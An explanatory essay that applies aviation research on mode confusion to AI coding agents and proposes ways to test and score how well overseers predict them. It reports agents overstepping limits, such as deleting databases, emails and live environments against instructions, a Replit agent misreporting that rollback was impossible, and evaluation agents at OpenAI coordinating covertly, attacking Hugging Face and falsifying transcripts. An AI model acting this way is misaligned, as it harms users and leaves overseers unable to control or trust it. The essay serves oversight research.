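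Comparing the manual with the machine is still useful. In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues in Leveson's group compared a pilot's guide with a specification of a flight management system's descent functions, using a partly invented design. The guide and the specification gave different conditions for starting an early descent. The system could also stop a descent because the aircraft was too fast, without changing the mode display. The group calls an uncommanded change like this an indirect mode change and lists it among six design features that invite confusion. The others are ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, poor feedback, limits on the operator's authority and unintended side effects, such as that of "Yes to all" in the worked example.

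Bredereke and Lankenau took the operator's beliefs from a real user of a robotic wheelchair that steers around obstacles by itself. The user was Lankenau, who drove the chair often and had read its source code. He still believed that the wheels always pointed straight ahead when the chair was standing still, but the joystick could turn them, and their direction can determine whether the chair gets past a nearby obstacle. The search also found that a user could give a second command before feeling the effect of the first. While writing the models, they had already noticed that the chair might swerve or brake because of an obstacle behind the user's head.

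Once Lankenau's beliefs had been corrected and the timing problem dealt with, a search of about 100,000 states found no further mismatches. This amounts to a proof that none remain, but only for one person's beliefs on the day he described them. Bolton and colleagues cite the psychologist Donald Norman's observation that real mental models are incomplete and unstable.

If the machine cannot be changed, operators have to learn a more accurate model of it. *Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, describes a training program built from the autopilot's own code. The program labels each control with what the control will do at that moment, so a trainee can see that the vertical speed wheel means "climb to the selected altitude at this rate" in normal flight and "fly away from the selected altitude" during capture. The labels fade as the trainee improves. The paper announces an experiment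 to test whether this helps pilots predict the autopilot, but reports no results.

Even a perfect comparison of modes would leave many surprises unexplained. Trippe and Mauro classified only ten of their 234 reported surprises as unexpected mode changes, and eleven as failed or frozen components. Mode changes may also have caused some of the 81 unexpected departures from an altitude or vertical path, so ten is probably an underestimate.

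### Does the method work for AI agents?

This comparison should work well for an agent's permission and planning modes. These modes are part of the ordinary software around the language model, and they follow explicit rules about when to show a prompt, what each answer does and when a plan counts as approved. A developer can put those rules in one table and the operator's model, taken from the documentation or from interviews with users, in another.

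Developers could look for surprises before building the tool. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) applied model checking to a written specification. They found 23 transitions where the specification left the behaviour undetermined, and traced these to three ambiguities. They also found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their interface rules.

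The number of states could become too large to search. If a tool remembers exceptions such as "always allow this command", each one adds an on/off variable. Twenty exceptions give about a million combinations, fewer than the tens of millions of states that Rushby describes as routine to search. Forty give about a trillion, so the developer would have to simplify the description.

The table also has to include every route to the same result. In the worked example, an agent might rewrite a file by running a command instead of proposing an edit. Because the developer's description of the tool leaves this out, the search would report no problem. Such omissions matter because an agent may try another route after several refusals, as happened to the practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed.

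The language model that chooses the actions is much harder to describe. Its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers and depends on all the text it has been given, so it has no list of modes and transitions to copy into a table. Treating every possible text as a state would give far too many states to search, and nobody could write down what an operator expects in each.

A developer can still include the model as a source of arbitrary events. In the worked example, the agent may propose an edit at any time, and the tables do not record which edit or why. A search can then establish what the surrounding software permits, regardless of what the model does. For the clean-up task, it could show whether the agent can delete the configuration file without a prompt, but not whether it will.

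Making the operator's model equally vague does not help. Bredereke and Lankenau argue that the two descriptions do not have to be identical. If *M* is the machine and *U* is the operator's model, they require

$$\text{traces}(M) \subseteq \text{traces}(U) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{failures}(M) \subseteq \text{failures}(U)$$

A trace is a sequence of events that can occur, and a failure is a trace together with events that the machine may refuse after it. The operator will never be surprised if the machine can do only what they think it might do, and can refuse only what they think it might refuse. An operator who believes that an agent might do anything, or nothing, at any moment meets both conditions, but cannot predict what the agent will do.

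Some researchers have replaced the tables with numerical measures. Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, proposes measuring conflict between a person and an AI system as the distance between what they observe, how they interpret it and what they do. For actions, the distance is

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{p} (u_{A,i} - u_{H,i})^2}$$

where the two *u* terms are the settings that the system and the person choose for control *i*, and there are *p* controls. This does not require a list of states, so it could in principle apply to a learned system. But it compares the system's action with what the person would do, which may be quite different from what the person expects the system to do. It also measures a disagreement at one moment and does not search for future ones. Wen illustrates the measure of interpretation with made-up numbers and acknowledges that human decisions are hard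 to quantify.

Model checking can also be combined with simulation, as Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) did in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* to look for surprises between pilots and automation. A developer could similarly use model checking for an agent's permission software and repeated trial runs for its language model. The trial runs would show how often the agent deletes unreferenced files in the situations tested, but they could not rule out a deletion in an untested situation.

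## Where do mode errors and surprises appear with AI agents?

Agent software has modes much like an autopilot's. A permission setting may change, or the agent may move from planning to acting. The agent's behaviour can also change without a change of mode, such as when an instruction drops out of a long session, an update alters the software or the language model, or the agent passes work to other agents.

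Loosely, anything stored in the system that affects its behaviour could count as a mode, even one sentence in the agent's instructions. Strictly, a mode is one of a few named states that the software around the language model tracks, with fixed rules for entering each state and for what it allows. The distinction matters to an overseer because software can show a strict mode on the screen, and a developer can check its rules in advance.

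### Permission settings

Permission settings are modes in the strict sense. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has six. In Manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In "accept edits" mode, it changes files in the working folder without asking. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic tells developers who build on Claude Code that the software may approve the same action, refuse it or send it for review, depending on the mode. A status bar shows which mode is active.

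Users can still make mode errors. Despite its name, "accept edits" also lets the agent delete and move files in the working folder. A developer who chose it for the clean-up task might expect a prompt before the agent deleted the old configuration file, but the agent would delete an ordinary file without one.

The effect of a key can also depend on when it is pressed. Shift+Tab normally moves to the next mode, but if a finished plan is waiting for approval, it approves the plan and the agent starts work. A user who only wants to leave plan mode has to press Esc first. The pilot at Bangalore had a similar problem when selecting a lower altitude. One answer in Claude Code's permission prompt is clearer because its label, "Yes, and switch to auto mode", describes both effects.

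In July 2026, OpenAI looked into a handful of reports that its GPT-5.6 model had unexpectedly deleted files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said the deletions happened most often in "full access" mode, with no automatic review and no sandbox (an isolated area that limits what an agent can reach). He said the model had deleted the user's home folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary folder. Full access mode removed protections that might have contained the mistake, but did not cause it. Some of these users may have forgotten that full access was on, which would be a mode error, while others may have accepted the risk.

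### Planning and acting

Many coding agents also have a planning mode, in which the agent reads files and proposes changes but should edit nothing until the user approves. This is also a mode in the strict sense, at least where the software enforces it. In Claude Code, approving a plan also changes the permission mode. The user's answer determines whether the agent asks before each edit or carries on without routine prompts.

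Some users have seen an agent leave planning mode by itself. *I can't believe this bug is back again*, a report about an April 2026 version of the code editor Cursor, describes an agent that asked the user about the scope of a plan and took the answer as permission to begin. The software recorded that the user had rejected the switch, but still sent the agent a message that it was in "Agent mode". The user noticed before the agent edited anything. Cursor's staff replied that they were already tracking this class of bug. An earlier report, *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, describes lost data, deleted files and almost 50 unwanted new files.

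These are uncommanded mode changes, like the switch out of vertical speed mode that surprised 737-300 pilots. But the autopilot followed a fixed rule that pilots could have learned. Cursor's users had no such rule, because the agent misread a sentence and the software then mishandled the refusal.

Other failures look the same to the user but have a different cause. In *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE*, a Cursor agent ran destructive commands after the user had told it to run nothing. Cursor's staff treated this as a breach of plan mode's limits, not as a change of mode. Plan mode includes a written instruction not to edit, which the model can fail to follow. If the mode never changed, even an accurate mode display would not have warned the user.

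In *Planning-Mode outbreak*, a user of Google's Antigravity complained that the agent had started work while in "Planning" mode. Someone replied that the name was a misnomer, because the mode only makes the agent think harder before it responds. If that is right, the software worked as designed, but the label misled the user about what the mode does.

A user can also believe in a mode that does not exist. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze" and expected no changes to live systems. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin learned of this only afterwards. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not roll the database back, and he recovered the data himself.

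Replit's chief executive afterwards announced an automatic separation between test and live databases, and said the company was working on a planning-only mode. The freeze therefore seems to have existed only as an instruction to the agent. Lemkin's mental model included a "frozen" state that the software did not have. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of safety failures in coding agents, describes a similar case in which a user told an agent not to modify any existing code, but it changed core configuration files and the system then failed to start.

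### Instructions that drop out of a long session

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows too long, the agent's software may replace the older text with a summary, a step developers call compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the instruction stops affecting what the agent does. To the overseer, this can have the same effect as a switch from "ask first" to "act" that nobody commanded. It is not strictly a mode change, because the software keeps no list of the surviving instructions and no label changes.

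In February 2026, OpenClaw apparently started deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, without her approval. OpenClaw is a general-purpose agent that runs on the user's own computer and can send messages, edit files and run commands. Yue had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox before she tried it on her real one, as Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*.

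Yue noticed the deletion while it was under way, but she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the entire inbox was lost, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that more than 200 emails were lost, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempted deletion.

The weeks of testing gave Yue good evidence about how the agent handled a small inbox. In posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which removed her instruction. More tests on the small inbox would not have exposed the problem. This is her own diagnosis, and she was not sure it was complete. She had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and thought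 she might have missed one.

### Updates

An update replaces the rules themselves, so it is not a mode, but it can change the mode in which people start. Auto mode launched as a research preview that developers had to switch on, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In recent versions, terminal sessions normally start in auto mode unless the user or their organisation has chosen another. Someone who never changed the setting used to see a prompt before most edits and commands, and now sees few. Claude Code displays a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode by default, and the status bar shows "auto mode on".

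Some updates change how a mode works without changing its label. Claude Sonnet 5 reviews actions in auto mode by default, but some sessions use a different model, and Anthropic has been moving the review to its own servers in stages. The status bar shows "auto mode on" in all these cases, though users can run a separate command to check whether the server is doing the review. A new main model could also delete files more readily, or ask fewer questions, without any change to the modes or their labels. Evidence on how behaviour changes with a new main model comes mainly from experiments that give successive models the same tasks.

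### Work passed to other agents

When an agent hands part of a task to sub-agents, the number of actors grows, though the modes may not change. The overseer may never read the instructions that one agent gives another. An agent can also inherit authority. In December 2025 Amazon's Kiro agent, working on a bug with an engineer's elevated permissions, deleted and recreated a live environment. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that this took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Two people normally have to approve such changes.

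A much larger case occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running cybersecurity evaluations with tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of the agents had been communicating on a message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with that one agent. An overseer could not have told what an agent was actually working on from the task OpenAI had given it.

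OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant these observations were. The evaluations resumed, and by 8 July agents were communicating again. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. In Endsley's terms, staff had perceived some of the relevant facts in May, but the leaders did not understand them and so could not project what would follow.

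Knowing more about the tasks might have helped overseers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An overseer who expected agents to behave differently when stuck could have watched those runs most closely. However, OpenAI found this pattern only afterwards, when knowing what to look for made it much easier to find.

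METR's account has limits too. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of activity. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they considered these agents often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which matters because overseers rely on transcripts as pilots rely on cockpit displays.

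### Twenty students and OpenClaw

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) covers more ordinary use than the incidents that become public because something went badly wrong. Twenty computer science undergraduates each spent 25 to 30 minutes completing five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, on a computer with invented documents and a test email account. All had used ChatGPT, and 12 had some experience of tools that act for the user, but none had used OpenClaw or anything comparable. After each task they gave ratings from 1 to 5 and wrote down what had been most confusing or risky.

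| Task | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask before acting | Understood beforehand what it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 | 4.00 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.20 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.75 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.70 |

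All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted to see a preview. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had also saved a file to the folder. One complained that the agent "failed to mention" the file.

Pochampally and colleagues call the reaction to the email "delegation regret", meaning that users accept the quality of an action but would not have authorised it. They distinguish this from automation surprise, in which the operator is confused about what the system did. The distinction makes sense here because the task was to send an email, and at least one student had explicitly told the agent to send it once it was written. These students knew an email would go out, but many were wrong about whether the agent would pause first. The unannounced file is closer to the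 surprises pilots describe.

However, the study did not measure prediction, because nobody asked the students beforehand what the agent would do. The closest measure is the last column of the table, which records how well students felt they understood, and its differences between tasks were not statistically significant. The written question asked for the most confusing or risky part, which invited complaints and makes 20 out of 20 less remarkable than it looks. Eight students brought up a harmless extra file, which is perhaps better evidence of a real gap between what they expected and what the agent did.

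### How many incidents involve a wrong expectation?

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure, which can overlap. The most common, with 261 incidents (38%), is "boundary violation", in which the agent does more than the user understood they had delegated. In one case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In 38 incidents (5%), users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next.

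The 38% share for boundary violations is only a rough guide to how often people mispredict agents. The researchers classified what incident records and news reports described, and did not question the users. The category is also wide enough to include an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot, which has little to do with anticipating a series of actions. In most of the 695 incidents, the user was involved at every step, but boundary violations also made up 38% of the 242 in which the system took the lead.

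Greater autonomy was more clearly associated with a lack of time to intervene. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and the system was taking the lead in 54 of those. One coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

According to the paper, none of these counts should be read as a rate in everyday use, because unexpected but harmless agent behaviour seldom makes the news. The search also missed some relevant records. A check of 280 records it had passed over found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that roughly 230 are missing overall.

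### How well does the comparison with aviation hold?

The deletion of Yue's emails meets all three of Woods and Sarter's conditions that make a surprise likely. The agent acted although she had told it to wait, nothing seems to have warned her that the instruction was gone, and her weeks of testing gave her no reason to expect it.

Agents may give users weaker feedback than aircraft give pilots. Pilots who miss a mode label can still notice that the aircraft is climbing when it should be level, but deleting a file produces no comparable physical sign. One user asked an agent to tidy a desktop, could not see which files it was removing, and discovered the problem when a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

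Some evidence also suggests that people can get good results from an agent without understanding the work, much as the 737-300 pilots could operate a system they could not predict. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent produced more accurate programs but scored much lower on questions about their own code, even though the agent had shown them its edits for approval. The parallel with the pilots is loose because the questions were about the program, not the agent. The questions closest to prediction asked how the website would change if a piece of code changed, and the gap did not clearly appear on those.

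AI agents differ most from aircraft automation in the range of actions open to them. A flight management system follows fixed rules, whereas an agent chooses from countless permitted actions. Aviation's remedies, such as clearer labels and better mode displays, can remind an overseer what the agent may do without asking, but they do little to help the overseer predict which action it will choose.

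Pilots also study a particular aircraft before they fly it, whereas the students in the OpenClaw study received a written scenario and started work. A course for agent users would go out of date quickly. Anthropic's description of Claude Code's permission modes mentions at least a dozen software versions that changed or added details of how the modes work. A pilot's experience with one type of aircraft stays useful for years, but an agent user may have to relearn which expectations still hold after each update.

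## How can a person's ability to anticipate an agent be tested and scored?

To test whether a person can anticipate an agent, a researcher has to record what the person expects before the agent acts, then compare that with what the agent does. Many studies of AI users, including Pochampally and colleagues' study of OpenClaw, record only users' reactions afterwards.

Prediction tests are one of several ways to study mental models. Sanchez and colleagues also list interviews, thinking aloud, explaining the system to someone else, comprehension scales, drawing and card sorting. Results are hard to compare across methods because each makes different assumptions about what a mental model is. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, found that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on theory. Answers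 on a prediction test can be checked against what the agent does. This matters because a developer might draw a convincing diagram of a coding agent and still wrongly expect it to ask before deleting an old configuration file.

### Pausing a run

The best-studied way to question someone during a task comes from flight simulators. In the late 1980s Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, to find out what pilots know about their situation at a given moment. Endsley's chapter in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995) describes the procedure:

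1. The researcher works out what an operator needs to know to do the job, and writes questions that cover all of it, including what will happen next.
2. At a random moment, the researcher freezes the simulation and blanks the displays.
3. The operator answers a random selection of the questions, guessing if unsure.
4. The simulation resumes. The researcher marks each answer right or wrong against the recorded state of the simulation, and marks skipped questions as wrong.

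The timing of the pauses has to be random because participants in earlier studies learned to predict pauses that were tied to particular events. The questions have to range widely because people pay more attention to a topic once they know they will be asked about it. Endsley also recommends three to five practice pauses, and found that 30 to 60 answers to each question were enough to compare two designs.

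Researchers can easily adapt this to software agents, since they can suspend an agent between steps without endangering anyone. In the clean-up task, they might pause the run just after the agent finds that nothing in the project refers to the configuration file. They would ask the developer whether the agent will delete the file, edit it, ask about it or do something else. If they save the agent's state, they can also resume the run from there many times and count how often the agent deletes the file.

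Researchers who pause a run to question the developer have to decide whether to hide the agent's log. Hiding it tests whether the developer has been keeping up with the run. Leaving it visible tests how well the developer can predict the agent with the information normally available. This is closer to what an overseer does when deciding whether to approve a step. Sarter and Woods left the displays on when they tested pilots. A later technique, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), does the same and measures how long people take to answer.

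Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, compared the evidence for these techniques across 14 systematic reviews. SAGAT detected the difference that researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. SPAM did so in 64% of studies. A study counted as a success if its result matched the researchers' theory, so these percentages are only as reliable as the theories. They also cover situation awareness as a whole, and prediction is only one part of that.

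A pause might change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated missions in total. Neither a pause nor the expectation of one had a significant effect on how many enemy aircraft the pilots shot down or how often they were shot down. However, six pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect. The reviews that Moens and colleagues examined disagree about whether SAGAT is intrusive. One review found no harm to performance in any of 11 SAGAT studies, but some harm to performance or workload in six of 15 SPAM studies.

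Someone who knows what is happening now may still predict poorly what will happen next. In another chapter of Garland and Endsley's collection, Collier and Follesø describe a version of SAGAT for nuclear control rooms. Operators say how readings such as the water level in a tank have changed, how they compare with normal, and how they will change over the next few minutes. In a study of six people, scores on the questions about the future had no significant relationship with scores on the other two kinds. The sample was tiny, but the result is a reason to ask about the future directly.

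Researchers also have to decide in advance how exact a prediction must be. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) showed people three runs of a simple scripted agent and the start of a fourth, and had them predict its next five steps. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) had language models predict a partner's next action, and scored the type of action separately from its details. It also compared a strict rule, which accepted only the partner's next action, with a looser one that accepted the current action too. Giving the models more information about their partner mainly helped them predict the type of action. Knowing that an agent will delete something may be enough for the developer to refuse a permission, but to protect the right file, the developer needs to know which one the agent will delete.

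### Predicting new and altered cases

Pausing a run lets researchers test someone partway through that run. To test whether people have learned how the system behaves in general, researchers can show them examples and then test them on cases they have not seen.

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 1,250 people could predict how 25 algorithms would rank social media posts. Each participant first studied a feed that one algorithm had ranked. They then practised predicting which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, and learned after each answer whether they were right. Finally, they made more predictions without feedback. Random guessing would get half of these right.

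The participants also described the rule they thought the algorithm followed. About 8% got at least 80% of their predictions right even though their description matched the real rule poorly or not at all. For example, one algorithm ranked posts only by likes, but posts with many likes also tend to have many views and replies, so a participant who thought it ranked posts by views or replies could still predict well.

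An overseer could predict an agent correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose a coding agent deletes files that nothing refers to, and the developer believes it deletes files that are old. In most projects the old files are also the unused ones, so the developer predicts well until the agent encounters an old file that is still in use, or a new one that isn't. A test will expose the mistake only if it includes cases where the two rules lead to different predictions.

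Researchers can also find such mistakes by showing someone what a system did in one case, changing the input, and asking them to predict what it will do now. In the clean-up task, a researcher could tell the developer that the agent deleted the configuration file, then ask what it would have done if the file had contained the comment "used by the nightly script". The answer depends on whether the agent reads the file before deleting it, which the developer may never have considered.

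Researchers often test explanations by measuring *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well an observer who has seen a model's answer and its explanation can predict the model's answer to a changed input. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, built 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. The predictor saw a model's answer to one question in each pair and predicted its answer to the other, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The difference between the two scores measures how much the explanation helped.

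Their second question was another question about the same passage, chosen at random. This is a larger change than adding one comment to a file, so it reveals less about which details the model's behaviour depends on. A human predictor would also remember their first answer when making the second prediction, so a study with people would need either separate groups or different cases for predictions with and without the explanation.

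### Forecasting evaluation results

A company deciding whether to release an agent has to anticipate how it will behave in many untested situations. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes testing whether developers can do this. Developers already run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Chan suggests they also forecast the results of further evaluations before anyone runs them.

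In Chan's main example, a regulator looks at a developer's existing results and designs a new set of similar tests. The developer gets a detailed description of the new tests and predicts whether the model will pass each one, working in a monitored environment so that they can't run the tests themselves. The regulator then compares the predictions with the results. If the developer does little better than chance, the regulator has a reason to demand more testing or closer monitoring.

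A control group would help the regulator judge the score. Chan suggests using people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and how much computing power went into training it. A developer that scores no better than this group seems to have learned little from its own evaluations.

The direction of the errors also matters, because a developer who underestimates a dangerous ability may release a model that should have been withheld. But if the regulator penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates, developers can protect themselves by overestimating everything. Chan suggests that the regulator could also grade the reasoning behind each forecast, or penalise developers who consistently overestimate.

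Chan acknowledges that the time spent on forecasts might be better spent running more evaluations. But evaluations cannot cover everything that happens after release, because users constantly make requests that no evaluator tried. The forecasts give some idea of how far the developer's understanding extends beyond its own tests, but they cannot show that it extends to real use, because the second set of evaluations is also artificial.

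Chan's example uses outcome predictions, since the developer predicts only whether the model will pass. A regulator could also ask for a frequency, such as the percentage of clean-up runs in which the agent will delete a file still in use.

### Asking about surprise afterwards

Asking people when a system last surprised them is easy and covers real working conditions, but, as with the surveys of pilots, it only captures surprises they noticed. This problem is probably worse with coding agents, because a user who never opens the log may not learn that the agent edited an extra file.

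People's ratings of their own awareness after a task are not a good substitute for testing it. According to Moens and colleagues, these ratings mostly have little or no correlation with scores on SAGAT or SPAM. They seem to reflect how confident people felt and how hard they were working, and people who succeeded at the task may rate their awareness too highly. For example, a developer whose clean-up went well may report having understood the agent throughout, even if they didn't.

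Reports of surprise are more useful for deciding what to test, which is how Sarter and Woods used theirs. Before each run, users could also write down what they expect the agent to do. Someone could then compare these notes with the log to find mismatches the users missed.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose an overseer predicts, in a series of cases, whether an agent will ask before deleting a file. The simplest score is accuracy, the percentage of predictions that are right. Accuracy means little without the base rate, which is how often each behaviour occurs. If the agent asks in 90% of cases, an overseer with 85% accuracy has done worse than someone who always predicts that it will ask.

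Accuracy also treats a hesitant answer and a confident one alike. To tell them apart, the researcher can ask for a probability and calculate the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - y_i)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of cases, *f* is the probability the overseer gave that the agent would ask, and *y* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not. An overseer who says 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the agent asks and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. As Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probability, so overseers have no incentive to exaggerate or hedge.

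A third score measures how surprised the overseer should have been. If the overseer gave probability *f* to what the agent then did, the surprise is

$$-\log_2 f$$

measured in bits. Something the overseer thought 50% likely carries one bit of surprise, something 10% likely carries 3.3 bits, and something 1% likely carries 6.6. If the overseer had ruled it out completely, the surprise is infinite.

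This matters most when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent deletes a file that is still in use in 1% of runs. One overseer always predicts a 0% chance of this and another always predicts 3%. The first has the better expected Brier score, because 0% is closer to 1% than 3% is. But the first overseer has no reason to make a backup, and their surprise score becomes infinite the first time the agent deletes such a file.

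*The problem with the Brier score* concludes from a similar example that the Brier score cannot be trusted to choose between forecasts. That conclusion is too strong, since the true probability still gets the best expected score under either rule. The rules differ in how heavily they penalise particular mistakes. Researchers studying rare harm should probably report both scores and set a minimum probability that overseers can give, because a single zero for an event that then happens would make the average surprise infinite.

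The researcher can also compare the overseer's confidence with their accuracy. An overseer who said they were 90% sure on 40 occasions and was right on 30 of them was 75% accurate, so they were overconfident by 15 points. A person is well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy at every level. Calibration alone does not make an overseer useful, because someone who gives the base rate every time is also well calibrated. A useful overseer is also more confident when right than when wrong, so that low confidence is a sign that they need to check.

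These measures apply to the overseer's confidence. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kinds of measures under the heading "predictability", but applies them to the agent's confidence in its own work.

### The best achievable score

Agents do not always do the same thing when they meet the same situation twice, so even a perfect understanding of an agent would not produce perfect predictions. The limit is easy to derive for the Brier score. Suppose the agent asks with probability *p* in a certain situation, and the overseer gives the probability *f*. With probability *p* the agent asks, and the penalty is (1 − *f*)². Otherwise the penalty is *f*². The expected score is therefore

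$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = f^2 - 2pf + p = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term on the right is the penalty for giving the wrong probability, and it is zero when *f* equals *p*. The overseer's forecast doesn't affect the second term, so no forecast can have an expected Brier score below *p*(1 − *p*), though a forecaster may score lower by luck over a few cases.

This limit is directly related to how consistent the agent is. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, calculate the share of runs that succeed, and define outcome consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is that share. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Expanding the square gives

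$$p(1-p) = \frac{1-(2p-1)^2}{4}$$

so the best achievable Brier score is a quarter of what the consistency lacks to reach 1. The same formula works for any behaviour with two possibilities, including whether the agent asks. But the consistency has to be that of the behaviour the overseer is predicting. An agent might succeed at a task every time and take a different route on each run, and then an overseer could predict the outcome perfectly without being able to predict the steps.

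With only a few runs, the formula makes agents look more consistent than they are. If an agent asks exactly half the time, its true consistency is 0, but five runs cannot split evenly. The measured consistency would average 0.2, and the best achievable Brier score would appear to be 0.20 instead of 0.25. For *K* runs, multiplying the estimate of *p*(1 − *p*) by *K*/(*K* − 1) corrects this bias on average.

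The limit also assumes that the overseer can see everything that affects the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent deletes unreferenced files only when a hidden settings file allows it, and the settings file allows it in half of all projects. The agent does the same thing every time it runs on the same project. But an overseer who cannot see the setting has no way to tell the projects apart, and so can do no better than 50% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.25.

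In a commentary in Garland and Endsley's collection, Charles Billings makes a similar distinction, which he credits to Richard Pew. Ideal awareness would match the situation exactly, attainable awareness is the best anyone could do with the information available, and actual awareness is what people have. Billings argues that if expert operators consistently fall short of what is attainable, they need better training or a better presentation of the information. If what is attainable falls too far short of the ideal, the system usually isn't giving them information they need. In the example, training would not help the overseer predict the deletions, but displaying the hidden setting would.

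### A worked example

Suppose that in half the situations a coding agent meets, it always asks before deleting a file. In the other half, it asks 20% of the time. Overall, it asks 60% of the time.

Someone who knows only this base rate can be right 60% of the time by always predicting that the agent will ask. If they instead give a 60% probability that it will ask every time, their expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

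The best possible predictor knows which kind of situation the agent is in. In the first kind, they are always right and their Brier score is 0. In the second, they predict that the agent will not ask, which is right 80% of the time. They put the chance of it asking at 20%, so their Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Averaging the two halves gives 90% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.08. The agent's consistency is 1 in the first kind and 0.36 in the second, an average of 0.68, and (1 − 0.68)/4 is also 0.08.

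An overseer will usually be somewhere in between. For example, an overseer might have a rough idea of when the agent asks. In half the cases they say there is a 90% chance that it will ask, and it asks in 85% of them. In the other half they say 30%, and it asks in 35%. This overseer is right 75% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.18.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Brier score | Average surprise (bits) |
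|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rate | 60% | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| The overseer | 75% | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| The same overseer, but always 100% sure | 75% | 0.25 | infinite |
| Best achievable | 90% | 0.08 | 0.36 |

If the overseer made the same predictions with complete certainty, their accuracy would stay the same, but their Brier score would be slightly worse than that of someone who knows only the base rate.

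To compare overseers of different agents, it helps to calculate how much of the possible improvement each has made:

$$\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{\text{baseline error} - \text{overseer's error}}{\text{baseline error} - \text{best achievable error}}$$

Economists call this ratio "completeness" and use it to judge their models. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) sets out the idea, and *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) gives the formula in this form. The overseer here has achieved half of the possible improvement in accuracy (15 points out of 30) and 37.5% of the possible improvement in Brier score (0.06 out of 0.16).

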